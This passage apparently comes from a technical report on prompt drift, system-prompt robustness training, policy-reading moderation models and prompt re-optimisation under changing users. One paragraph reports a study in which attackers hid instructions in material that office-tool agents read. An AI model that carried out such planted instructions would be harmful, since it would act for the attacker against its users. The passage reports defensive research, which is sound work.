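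Personas can also change accuracy. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems under 16 personas, covering science experts, education levels, character traits and jobs. They measured stability by dividing each model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best, so a score of 1 means the persona makes no difference. Among published models, the Qwen3 family was more stable than Llama 3 or Gemma 3. The researchers link this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. But these families differ in many other ways, and most of the Qwen3 models had learned from larger models instead of going through RLVR.

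A controlled experiment gave a less tidy result. Oh and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same school mathematics problems and tested them on MATH500, a harder set:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst persona | Best persona | Stability | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 42.5% | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 34.6% | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
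| RLVR | 46.8% | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with varied personas | 47.1% | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was more stable than plain RLVR, mainly because it lowered accuracy under the best personas. A stability score alone can therefore make a worse model look better. The kind of training clearly affected sensitivity to the persona, but RLVR did not consistently produce the most stable models. On easy programming problems, plain RLVR was slightly less stable than the original model.

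The last row is PerMix-RLVR, the researchers' own method, which puts a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt of each training problem. The test personas were different from the training ones, so the model hadn't simply learned to cope with a fixed list. In the idealised model that Oh and colleagues analyse, if a persona starts with a probability μ of getting a problem right, training raises it to

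$$\alpha(\mu,\beta)=\frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu}{e^{1/\beta}\mu+1-\mu}$$

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 10, a persona that starts at 30% rises to 81% and one that starts at 50% rises to 91%. The ratio between them goes from 0.60 to 0.89, because the weaker persona has more room to improve.

The retailer could apply this idea without using RLVR. If it expects to change the assistant's tone every season, it could vary the tone in the system prompts of its training examples, so that the model is less likely to tie correct refunds to one voice. But a careless version of this training could make the assistant less stable. When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned on solutions rewritten in each persona's style, stability fell to 0.591, below that of the original model.

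### Training a model to obey its system prompt

Operators can combine training with prompts by using a model trained to follow system prompts in general and keeping the rules themselves in text that anyone can edit. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, tried this with prompts from real assistants on two public sites. One assistant was supposed to write only sales emails. When a user asked for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a TV subscription, Llama 3.1 8B wrote it, while GPT-4o replied that it only helped with sales.

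Mu and colleagues gathered 1,850 such prompts and had a language model write about ten user messages for each, half of them in conflict with the rules. They used GPT-4o's replies as training examples, then used DPO to favour GPT-4o's replies over those of a weaker model that broke the rules more often. Their main new test used 14 system prompts held out of the training data. Some messages in the test conflicted with the rules, and others included examples of unrelated tasks to distract the model.

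Better training examples gave modest gains, and adding direct preference optimization (DPO) gave large gains on some tests. After both, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o-mini on every benchmark in the study. In a separate test with simple office tools, attackers hid instructions in the material the model was reading. After training, the share of cases in which the model carried out the attacker's task fell from 4.2% to zero, and its success rate on the user's task rose from 25% to 28%.

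The models are now old, and the study doesn't compare a rule in the prompt with the same rule trained into the weights. It does show that a system prompt's authority comes from training, and that this authority can extend to prompts the model didn't see in training. The retailer could therefore train the assistant once to respect its instructions, then change the line about competitors' prices whenever necessary. Even the strongest models in the study still had trouble with long lists of rules.

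### A written content policy or a trained classifier

Platforms revise their rules on which posts to remove as new kinds of abuse appear. The traditional tool for content moderation is a classifier, a model trained on thousands of posts that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from the labels, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

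OpenAI's alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a pair of open models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The operator supplies a written policy along with each post, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. To change the policy, the operator edits the text. OpenAI based the models on the approach of its internal tool Safety Reasoner, which it trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgements, so this is another case of training a model to apply rules that stay outside its weights.

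OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the following scores. In the first column, the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The other columns use F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
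|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The score of 46% is low partly because the scoring is strict. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the model made independent errors on each, it could be right about 86% of the time on any one policy and still score 46%. It is more informative to compare the score with that of the same model before the extra training, which was about 14 points lower when the model read the same policies. Putting rules in a prompt is much more effective when the model has been trained to apply rules.

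The tables don't include a traditional classifier, so they can't show how much accuracy an operator gives up for the flexibility. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, but it gives no figures. It also hasn't published a test in which the policy changes and both methods have to adapt. Its claim that Safety Reasoner lets it update policies faster than retraining would is plausible, but it is based on OpenAI's own experience.

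The argument for a written policy is that labels don't record the reasons for decisions. Suppose the retailer has 20,000 old moderation decisions on customer reviews and now decides to allow swearing. A review labelled "remove" may have been removed because it contained swearing, because it threatened a member of staff, or both. Someone has to look at those reviews again before the classifier can be trained on the new rule, and until then the old classifier keeps applying the old one. With a written policy, the retailer can handle this concept shift with one edit.

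A stable policy changes the calculation. The labels stay valid and accumulate, and they also settle borderline cases that the written policy describes only vaguely. A small classifier is cheaper to run as well. Let *C* be the cost of labelling and training for one version of the policy, *s* the saving on each post compared with having a large model read the policy, *N* the number of posts per day and *T* the number of days until the policy next changes. On cost alone, training pays off when

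$$N\,T\,s > C$$

If retraining costs $10,000 and saves $0.002 per post, a platform with 50,000 posts a day breaks even after 100 days. It would never recover the cost if its policy changed every month and it had to retrain each time, but a policy that lasted a year would save it more than three times what it spent.

Running a model that reads a policy can take a lot of compute. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. To limit this, it uses small classifiers to flag relevant content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. The detailed rules remain easy to change, but the small classifiers can go out of date. If the retailer bans a new kind of fake review that its classifier was never trained to detect, those reviews will never reach the model that reads the updated policy.

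## Detecting drift and re-optimising a deployed prompt

Noticing that a prompt has gone out of date can be harder than rewriting it, which an operator can often do quickly. The direct way to check is to compare recent answers with correct ones. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, correct answers often arrive late or never, so operators use indirect signs instead, such as changes in the requests or scores from an LLM judge. These signs can raise false alarms and miss real problems, and only two of the review's sources monitored concept shift.

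### Tracking requests without reading them

Some operators can't read the requests. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft handles this in an assistant for office software with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules keep the users' text inside a protected environment, so Microsoft can't use a measure like MAUVE, which Seegmiller and Preum computed from the requests themselves.

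Microsoft's system, ProxyDrift, replaces each conversation with a 21-field form, and only the form leaves the protected environment. After a session ends, a language model inside that environment reads the conversation and fills in 17 of the fields, including what the user wants done, the subject, the tone and the type of document expected. Ordinary code fills in the other four, which are the language, the length in words, the length in characters and the types of file attached. If the model enters a value that the form doesn't allow, a program returns an error message and the model tries again, up to ten times.

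The retailer could use a much shorter form, with fields for the topic, the language and the customer's mood. It would then see the share of warranty messages rise from 10% to 40% without storing any messages.

To measure drift, ProxyDrift compares each field's values in live traffic with those in the test set that developers use to check new versions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance *d*, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence but always lies between 0 and 1. A raw distance is hard to interpret, because 0.3 could be large for one field and small for another. Levit and colleagues therefore calibrate it against chance:

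$$a(P,O)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d(P,O)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[d(P,\pi(O))]}\right)$$

*P* is the set of shares in live traffic and *O* is the set of shares in the test set. The shuffle π reassigns the test set's shares to values at random, and the expectation is an average over 50,000 shuffles. A field scores 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the test set is no closer to live traffic than a random reassignment would be.

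Suppose the retailer's test set still has last year's mix of 90% deliveries and 10% warranties, while live traffic is now 60% deliveries and 40% warranties. The distance between the two mixes is about 0.30. Swapping the test set's shares, the only other way to assign them, gives a distance of 0.46, so the average distance by chance is 0.38. The score is 1 − 0.30/0.38, or about 0.21. Levit and colleagues call any score below a third "bad".

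If live traffic is split equally between all of a field's values, every shuffle of the test set is the same distance from the live traffic, so this calibration gives any mismatch, however small, a score of 0.

The fields then go into one overall score, a weighted average. Experts decide how much each field matters, and a field counts for less if it repeats information from fields already included. Its weight is multiplied by

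$$g=\max(0,\,1-0.8\,r)$$

where *r* measures how much of the field's information the earlier ones already carry. A message's length in words, for example, nearly determines its length in characters. If the overlap is 0.9, the second measure counts for only 28% of its normal weight.

The overall score still compares each field separately, so it can miss changes in how values combine. Suppose half of the retailer's messages are about warranties and half are in French. If warranty problems move from English-speaking customers to French-speaking ones, both shares can stay at one half and the score won't change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tested methods that compare several columns together, using a table of 137.5 million rows from the online shop Trendyol's recommendation system. The most consistent method detected about 80% of the stronger shifts, with false alarms about 3% of the time.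 The tests used tables of product features, but the same kind of test could in principle run on ProxyDrift's forms.

### Replacing an ageing test set

Levit and colleagues compared Microsoft's hand-made test set for creating Excel files with a week of live traffic from April 2026. It scored 0.284. They couldn't copy real requests into a new test set, so they generated artificial ones from the forms:

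1. Measure how much each pair of fields reveals about each other.
2. Keep the strongest links that connect all the fields without forming a loop, which gives what statisticians call a Chow–Liu tree.
3. Draw a value for the field at the root of the tree, then a value for each linked field that fits the one before it.
4. Ask a language model to write a request that matches the completed form.

The tree prevents the implausible requests that are common when a program draws every field independently, such as one for a legal document in a casual tone.

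With few records, two fields can look related by chance. ProxyDrift therefore multiplies the measured strength of each link by

$$\frac{N}{N+5mn}$$

where *N* is the number of records and *m* and *n* are the numbers of possible values. This is a simpler way of writing the paper's formula. For the 25 kinds of intent and 21 subjects on the form, the multiplier is one half at 2,625 records and almost 1 at a million.

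A sample of about 1,000 forms drawn with the tree scored 0.917 against live traffic, and one drawn without it scored 0.897. High scores were nearly guaranteed because both methods draw from the same live shares used to compute the score. The small difference is also weak evidence about the tree, since the score doesn't measure combinations.

Two other checks by Levit and colleagues are more informative. They turned 450 completed forms into requests and had the classifier fill in a new form for each one. The average mismatch between the original and new forms was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.16 after they merged values that the model kept confusing and rewrote the definitions. They also asked a language model to tell 100 artificial requests from 100 real ones. It was right 54% of the time, mainly because it labelled almost everything real. Its accuracy rose to 65% when they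 gave it a list of typical signs of artificial text. Typos and switches between languages were among the signs of a real request, so the artificial test set may be tidier than what users send.

### What ProxyDrift shows about quality

An LLM judge scored the Excel assistant's accuracy at 3.71 on a five-point scale with the artificial test set, down from 4.29 with the old one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old test set had made the assistant look better than it was. This is plausible, but the artificial requests might also be harder than real ones, and the paper doesn't report scores for real requests on the same scale.

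They also looked for links between the form and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Seven fields helped slightly to predict the ratings of 5,293 interactions. Messages that showed frustration got a thumbs-down 93% of the time, but a frustrated user may already have had a bad answer. The paper appears to swap the overall ratings of its two feedback sets, reporting one as 70.5% positive in one place and 27% in another.

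In a second study of ratings, users complained somewhat more when a question depended on a spreadsheet's formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but they led the researchers to investigate, and they found that the assistant received a shortened version of each spreadsheet that left out some of this information. Restoring it fixed 8 of 20 sampled failures. The researchers don't report whether any previously good answers got worse. Rewriting the prompt would probably not have helped, because the model never received the missing information.

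ProxyDrift detects that requests have changed and suggests where to look. It can't detect a concept shift, such as a shorter returns window, because its form describes only what users asked. Levit and colleagues leave linking the form's fields to live measures of quality for future work.

Human checks on a small sample can fill part of this gap. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a model. Suppose an LLM judge rates 90% of the retailer's last 10,000 answers as correct. Staff check 200 of those 10,000 answers. The judge rated 92% of this sample as correct, but only 87% were. The judge's rating is about five points too high, so a better estimate for all 10,000 is 85%. In tests on question-answering benchmarks, the method shortened the average time to an alarm, and a more accurate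 labelling model made the estimates tighter.

### PromptOps and its four decisions

An LLM judge's prompt can go out of date like any other. *PromptOps* tests what happens when an operator keeps re-optimising a judge's prompt as conversations come in. The judge reads turns from German and English conversations with shopping chatbots and scores them from 1 to 5. The target is the average of human ratings for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the judge's error is its average distance from that target. Each run contains 500 turns.

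The researchers divide the work of maintaining the prompt into four decisions:

- When to optimise. The default is a schedule with passes after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so the gaps grow by half each time.
- Which optimiser to run. There are five, and an operator can run several in a row.
- Which records to use. By default, the optimiser learns from the records since the last pass and chooses between candidate prompts on the records from the pass before.
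- What to edit. Rubric Synthesis rewrites only the scoring guidelines, while other optimisers rewrite the instructions or choose scored examples to include.

Rubric Synthesis has a larger model, GPT-5.4, write twelve sets of guidelines, six from scratch and six by revising the current set. It then tests all twelve and the current prompt on a small batch of records and keeps the best. The medium version, Rubric(M), uses 16 records. Another optimiser, TPE, searches for a good combination of scored examples.

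To simulate drift, the researchers changed the distribution of human scores abruptly after item 214. The next scheduled pass came at item 265, so the judge scored 51 items with a prompt built for the old distribution. The table shows results for the smaller judge model, GPT-5.4-nano, on one of three types of stream. Each percentage is the reduction in error compared with keeping the starting prompt unchanged, with the error in brackets.

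| Optimiser | Before the shift (items 164–214) | Just after (215–265) | After the next pass (266–417) | End (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric(M) | 58% (0.37) | −12% (0.66) | 11% (0.69) | 25% (0.52) |
| GEPA | 53% (0.39) | 1% (0.61) | 17% (0.58) | 16% (0.61) |
| GEPA, then TPE | 51% (0.41) | 21% (0.49) | 26% (0.51) | 27% (0.51) |
| SIMBA, then Rubric(M) | 58% (0.37) | 7% (0.61) | 5% (0.58) | 34% (0.46) |

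SIMBA is an optimiser that adds rules and examples in small steps. Just after the shift, Rubric(M)'s prompt did worse than the unoptimised prompt. GEPA followed by TPE lost more than half of its advantage but stayed ahead throughout.

The starting prompt was a weak baseline. A program had generated it, and the version printed in the paper covers only bias, although the human ratings also include toxicity and personalisation. It also instructs the judge to score each response "relative to the others", but the judge is given only one. Some of the early improvement probably came from fixing these faults.

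The percentages also depend on how well the starting prompt did. Its error, calculated from the table, was roughly 0.85 before the shift and 0.6 just after it, so it did better on the new conversations. Rubric(M)'s fall from 58% to −12% therefore reflects both a higher error for the optimised prompt and a lower error for the starting prompt. The percentage later rose to 11% even though the judge's error also rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

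### Why the first rebuild didn't help more

The choice of records may explain why Rubric(M) recovered so slowly. At item 265, the optimiser learned from items 164 to 265, half of which came after the shift. But under the default rule it chose the winning prompt using items 96 to 163, which all came from before the shift, so it could easily reject a prompt that suited the new conversations. At item 417, half the records used to choose the winner still came from before the shift. *PromptOps* doesn't test this explanation, but an operator can avoid the problem by using the newest records to choose between prompts.

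Results on another type of stream fit this explanation. There, Rubric(M)'s error was 55% lower than the starting prompt's before the shift, 78% higher just after it, and 106% higher after the pass at item 265. By the end it was 36% lower. On the third type of stream, Rubric(M) never did worse than the starting prompt.

Optimised prompts don't always collapse when conditions change. With Gemma 4, an open model, as the judge, the medium version of SIMBA stayed at least 20% ahead of the starting prompt in every interval on all three types of stream. It was also expensive, using about 18.7 million tokens per run in an earlier test without any shift, while Rubric Synthesis was among the cheapest methods for both judges. An operator who picked the best value for money in a stable period could have chosen the optimiser that did worst when conditions changed.

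Some optimisers test edits on old cases to catch bad ones. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) counts the items that the previous prompt solved and the new one gets wrong, and treats a loss of more than 10% as a reason to stop. This is sensible while the rules stay the same, but after a policy change the operator has to relabel the old cases first, or the check will penalise a prompt for following the new policy.

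*PromptOps* compares its maintained prompt with only one fixed prompt, the starting one. The results therefore show that a maintained prompt eventually beats one that nobody optimised, but not how much of the final improvement came from the later rebuilds. To measure that re-optimisation gap, the researchers would have had to freeze the optimised prompt from item 163 and score it on the last 83 items alongside the rebuilt one.

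### Optimising when errors rise

A schedule can't react to a sudden change, so the researchers also tried a trigger based on the judge's errors. It averages the error over a window of the last 20 or 50 items and starts a new pass when the average reaches a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6. After each pass, the window empties and must refill.

The most responsive setting, with 20 items and a threshold of 0.4, did best. It cut Rubric(M)'s error over the whole stream by 11%, from 0.53 on the schedule to 0.47. It also cut GEPA's error to 0.49, but the paper gives two figures for GEPA on the schedule, 0.55 in one table and 0.59 in another. Both are described as the median error over the whole stream for the same judge and type of stream. The gain is 11% with the first figure and 17% with the second. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the smaller gain is safer to quote. With the least responsive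 setting, Rubric(M)'s error was 0.56, slightly worse than on the schedule.

These gains may come more from the number of passes than from better timing. The average error was above 0.4 even in the best runs, so the most responsive trigger must have fired often, perhaps nearly every time its window filled. That could mean more than 20 passes, compared with six on the schedule. A fair test would compare the trigger with a schedule of the same number of passes. Frequent passes would also have been much quicker to replace the old records used to choose between prompts.

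The size of the window matters more when errors are rare. In 200 messages, the retailer would expect about 17 errors at last year's accuracy of 91.5% and 38 at this year's 81%. Chance typically moves the first count by about 4 and the second by about 6, so the two accuracies are easy to tell apart. In 20 messages, it would expect about 2 errors at last year's accuracy and 4 at this year's, and chance could easily reverse that order.

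All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. In *PromptOps*, a human score arrived immediately after every item and was always treated as correct, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. If the retailer received its first reliable feedback two weeks after a change, even the most responsive trigger would fire two weeks late. The study also used only one benchmark and repeated each condition on only three samples.

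### Using live customers to choose a prompt

An operator who has no correct answers to score against can test prompts on live users instead. *SAGE* describes how Slingshot AI did this with its mental-health chatbot, Ash. In each of eight cycles, AI agents analysed recent conversations and proposed up to three new prompts, which clinicians reviewed. The company then gave different prompts to different users for about 48 hours. It rejected any prompt that did worse on tests of safety or flattery. It kept the remaining prompt that brought the most users back the next day, provided that prompt beat the current one.

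Adding up the measured gains gives a 29.4% increase in the share of users who returned. That figure is too high, because the best of several noisy results usually owes something to luck. A statistical correction for this lowered the estimate to 13.2%. Only two of the eight cycles gave a convincing result on their own, but the combined gain was statistically clear from the fifth cycle onwards.

The design handles drift well because it compares each new prompt with the current one on the same users over the same two days, so a change in the user population affects both equally. It can't show how much of the gain came from adapting to change, because the prompt might have improved just as much with a stable population. The study comes from the company that makes the product, and it measures whether users return, which doesn't necessarily mean they are healthier. The researchers defend this measure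 partly by citing a link between use of Ash and improvement in symptoms of depression.

### The cost of a new prompt and of new weights

GEPA is one of the few optimisers with a direct comparison of cost against training. It starts with one prompt and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training examples.
2. Have a language model read the records and the written feedback, then rewrite the prompt.
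3. Run the new prompt on the same three examples and discard it if it does no better.
4. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

In the first step, GEPA chooses among prompts that score best on at least one validation example, favouring those that score best on many. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always picked the prompt with the best average. This method also leaves the operator with a pool of different prompts. After a shift, the retailer could score the old pool on recent messages before running a new search, though nobody seems to have tested this.

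The *GEPA* study compares the optimiser with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes a model's weights by rewarding correct answers. It counts rollouts, each a scored run of the system on one example.

| Qwen3 8B | No optimisation | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
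| Checking claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, so GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer. The figure of "up to 35x fewer" in the study's abstract comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That figure counts GEPA's rollouts only up to its best result but includes all of GRPO's. GRPO also finished with a lower score on IFBench than the unoptimised model, so most of its 24,000 rollouts there were probably wasted.

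The comparison also favours GEPA because its feedback on the question-answering and claim-checking tasks named the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO learned only from a score. This is a real advantage of prompt optimisation, since a language model can read an explanation, but only when explanations are available. On AIME 2025, GRPO scored six points higher than GEPA. The researchers tried only a few settings for GRPO, and a team with more experience of training models might have got better results from it.

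Rollouts are only part of each method's cost. GRPO also needs powerful graphics processors to update the weights, and GEPA needs a model to rewrite the prompts. Optimising prompts for all six tasks with GEPA cost $86 on GPT-4.1 mini, or about $14 a task. The study gives no dollar figure for GRPO.

As with DSPy's searches, labelling will usually cost more than the search. On three of the tasks, GEPA used 150 examples for training and 300 for validation, which would take the retailer 15 hours to label at two minutes each. Training the model also needs labelled data or a reliable score, so re-optimising a prompt instead mainly saves computing and the work of deploying new weights, and saves much less of the work of finding out what the right answers are now.

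### How often to rebuild

The best time to rebuild a prompt depends on how much the data have shifted and how much keeping the old prompt harms results. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls this harm the staleness cost and points out that it depends on what users ask. Retraining gains little if the model is out of date only on subjects that nobody raises.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, look for the retraining schedule that minimises the combined cost of errors and retraining over a fixed period. They found that methods which retrain whenever they detect a shift work well when retraining is cheap, but retrain far too often when it is expensive. Their own method forecasts how well the current model and a retrained one would perform, and accounts for uncertainty in the forecast. It beat the alternatives on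 seven classification datasets. They didn't test it on prompts, but re-optimising a prompt involves the same trade-off.

As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose a rebuild costs the retailer *C*, including labelling and testing. Just after a rebuild the prompt causes no avoidable losses, but these then grow by *a* dollars a week, every week. If the retailer rebuilds every *T* weeks, the losses between rebuilds add up to $aT^2/2$, so the average cost per week is

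$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{aT}{2}$$

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{a}}$$

With *C* = $2,000 and *a* = $50, the best interval is about 9 weeks. If a rebuild costs four times as much ($8,000), perhaps because it involves fine-tuning, the best interval only doubles, to about 18 weeks.

| Weeks between rebuilds | Weekly cost, $2,000 rebuild | Weekly cost, $8,000 rebuild |
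|---|---|---|
| 4 | $600 | $2,100 |
| 9 | $447 | $1,114 |
| 18 | $561 | $894 |
| 26 | $727 | $958 |

The retailer doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. With the $2,000 rebuild, waiting 13 weeks instead of 9 raises the weekly cost by only about 7%. When each rebuild costs a lot, rebuilding far too often costs more than waiting far too long.

A product near the end of its life may not be worth rebuilding. One rebuild halfway through the remaining *T* weeks avoids $aT^2/4$ in losses, which covers the cost of a $2,000 rebuild only if the assistant has at least 13 weeks left. Regol and colleagues prove a more general but loose limit on the number of rebuilds. With the same figures, their limit rules out rebuilding only if the assistant has about seven weeks left or less, and it allows up to 45 rebuilds over a full year, whereas the formula above gives about six.

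The example assumes that each rebuild restores the prompt completely, but recovery was incomplete in *PromptOps*. Rubric(M)'s error rose from 0.37 before the shift to 0.52 at the end, and the error for GEPA followed by TPE rose from 0.41 to 0.51. If recovery is incomplete because the new messages are harder, the loss that a rebuild can't recover shouldn't count towards *a*. In the retailer's earlier example, a better prompt could recover only 5 of the 10.5 points of lost accuracy. Counting only that share of the $50 lengthens the best interval between rebuilds from 9 weeks to about 13.

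If the loss can be repaired but each rebuild fixes only half of it, perhaps because the optimiser chose its prompt using old records, the best interval between rebuilds shortens to about 5 weeks. To find out which case applies, the retailer can run a second search on newer records straight after the first and check whether the score improves again.

The formula also assumes gradual change. When the retailer changes its returns policy, it knows the date in advance and should update the prompt that day, regardless of the schedule.

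## What prompts leave unsaid, and what happens when rules are added

Changing one line of a system prompt is quick, but much of an assistant's behaviour comes from habits the model learned in training. The retailer's prompt may not mention customs duties or which language to reply in, but the assistant will still handle messages that involve them somehow. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits an essential requirement, so that several reasonable but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. For example, the prompt for a travel assistant might ask for friendly, personal advice without mentioning visas. Some models will remind travellers about entry rules anyway, and others won't.

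### What models do without being told

Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. About a third came from prompts that developers already use. GPT-4o proposed the others, some by brainstorming and some by reading smaller models' mistakes, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three annotators considered important.

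Each test prompt included 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. A script or an LLM judge then checked each reply against all 20. A human reviewer agreed with the LLM judge about 96% of the time.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. On average, they met a requirement about 23 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time:

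| Kind of requirement | Cases where models reliably met it unprompted |
|---|---|
| Format | 71% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65% |
| Applies to every request | 53% |
| All requirements | 41% |
| Applies only to some requests | 23% |
| Found by reading models' mistakes | 22% |

Developers therefore write many instructions for things the model would do anyway. They also write few rules for special cases. Such rules made up only 14% of the requirements from existing prompts, compared with 40% of the full list.

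### Unstated behaviour after a model update

Yang and colleagues then ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. In 22.9% of cases, accuracy on a requirement fell after an update. Some of these drops are probably noise, because the paper counts a drop of one percentage point as a fall, and that is only one reply out of 100.

Large drops are better evidence because chance rarely moves a score by 20 points on 100 replies. When the prompt left a requirement out, accuracy fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. On two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the rates were 4.3% and 2.3%. One GPT-4o update, released under the same model name, made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for that.

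These models are now old, and newer ones will have different defaults. The problem will probably remain as long as developers change defaults between versions, because a test set built from the prompt's rules won't cover behaviour that nobody wrote down.

### New users raise cases the text never covered

Yang and colleagues didn't test a change of users, but their scoring method shows how one could lower an assistant's score. Their judge counts a requirement as met whenever it doesn't apply. If 20% of travel requests involve crossing a border and the assistant never mentions visas, it still scores 80% on the requirement to mention them. If new customers raise the share of international trips to 60%, the score falls to 40%, even though the prompt and the model haven't changed.

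A gap like this is hard to find by reading a few conversations. Let *r* be the share of messages to which a requirement applies, *v* the share of those in which the assistant breaks it, and *d* the chance that a reader notices. To find at least one violation with probability *p*, a developer has to read about

$$N=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-r\,v\,d)}$$

messages. In the paper's example, the requirement applies to 20% of messages, the assistant breaks it half the time and the reader always notices. Finding it with 95% probability then takes about 29 messages. If the retailer has just started selling abroad and only 2% of messages raise customs duties, the same calculation gives about 300. By the time the problem is easy to spot, it may affect many customers.

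### The cost of listing everything

The obvious remedy is to write every requirement down. Yang and colleagues tested this with prompts containing 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. The models followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, GPT-4o followed 85.0%, missing about three per reply, and Llama 3.3 followed 79.7%, missing about four.

In about 11% of pairs of requirements, adding one lowered accuracy on the other by more than five points. For instance, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made the models less likely to describe error handling.

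Other losses had no obvious cause. GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81 points, and Llama's on mentioning whether transport was available fell by 64. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to the models' limited ability to follow instructions. The requirements for code explanations also include a 500-word limit, which may have contributed by leaving less room to meet the others. The travel list has no such limit, so length can't explain the loss on transport.

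This suggests that an operator with changing users could make its assistant worse by adding a reasonable rule each time a new group of customers complains, though the study didn't add rules one at a time or follow a product over time. Suppose a rule about customs duties applies to 2% of the retailer's messages and raises the share of those handled correctly from 40% to 95%, which improves 1.1% of all messages. If the longer prompt also makes the assistant miss an older rule in another 2% of messages, the new rule does more harm than good. The retailer could avoid much of this harm by inserting the customs rule only when the delivery address is abroad. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest dividing requirements between the parts of a larger system.

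### Choosing which rules to state

Their own remedy is to let an optimiser decide, using a separate check for each requirement. They tried two versions on Llama 3.3, starting from prompts with 19 requirements:

- COPRO-R rewrites the whole prompt. It is a variant of COPRO, a DSPy optimiser, and scores each candidate by the average accuracy on all 20 requirements. In the comparison, ordinary COPRO used a general mark out of ten from an LLM judge.
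- The Bayesian optimiser treats each requirement as a switch that is either on or off. It searches for the combination with the highest average accuracy, again counting all 20 requirements, including those it has switched off.

| Average accuracy | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
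| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Bayesian | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

The average gain was 5.8 points for COPRO-R and 3.8 for the Bayesian method, and the mean of the two is the 4.8% in the study's abstract. Travel advice barely improved. On code explanation, ordinary COPRO came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R when the researchers gave it the same budget of $5 per run, so much of COPRO-R's lead there may come from spending more.

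The Bayesian method also cut the prompts to roughly half their length, partly by dropping requirements that the model already met by default. The current model can follow a shorter prompt more easily, but more of its behaviour then depends on defaults that an update can change. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend continuously testing the full list of requirements, including those left out of the prompt, and choosing again which ones to include when the model changes. The same precaution makes sense when the users change, because the optimiser chose its rules using 30 old requests.

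### General advice that made results worse

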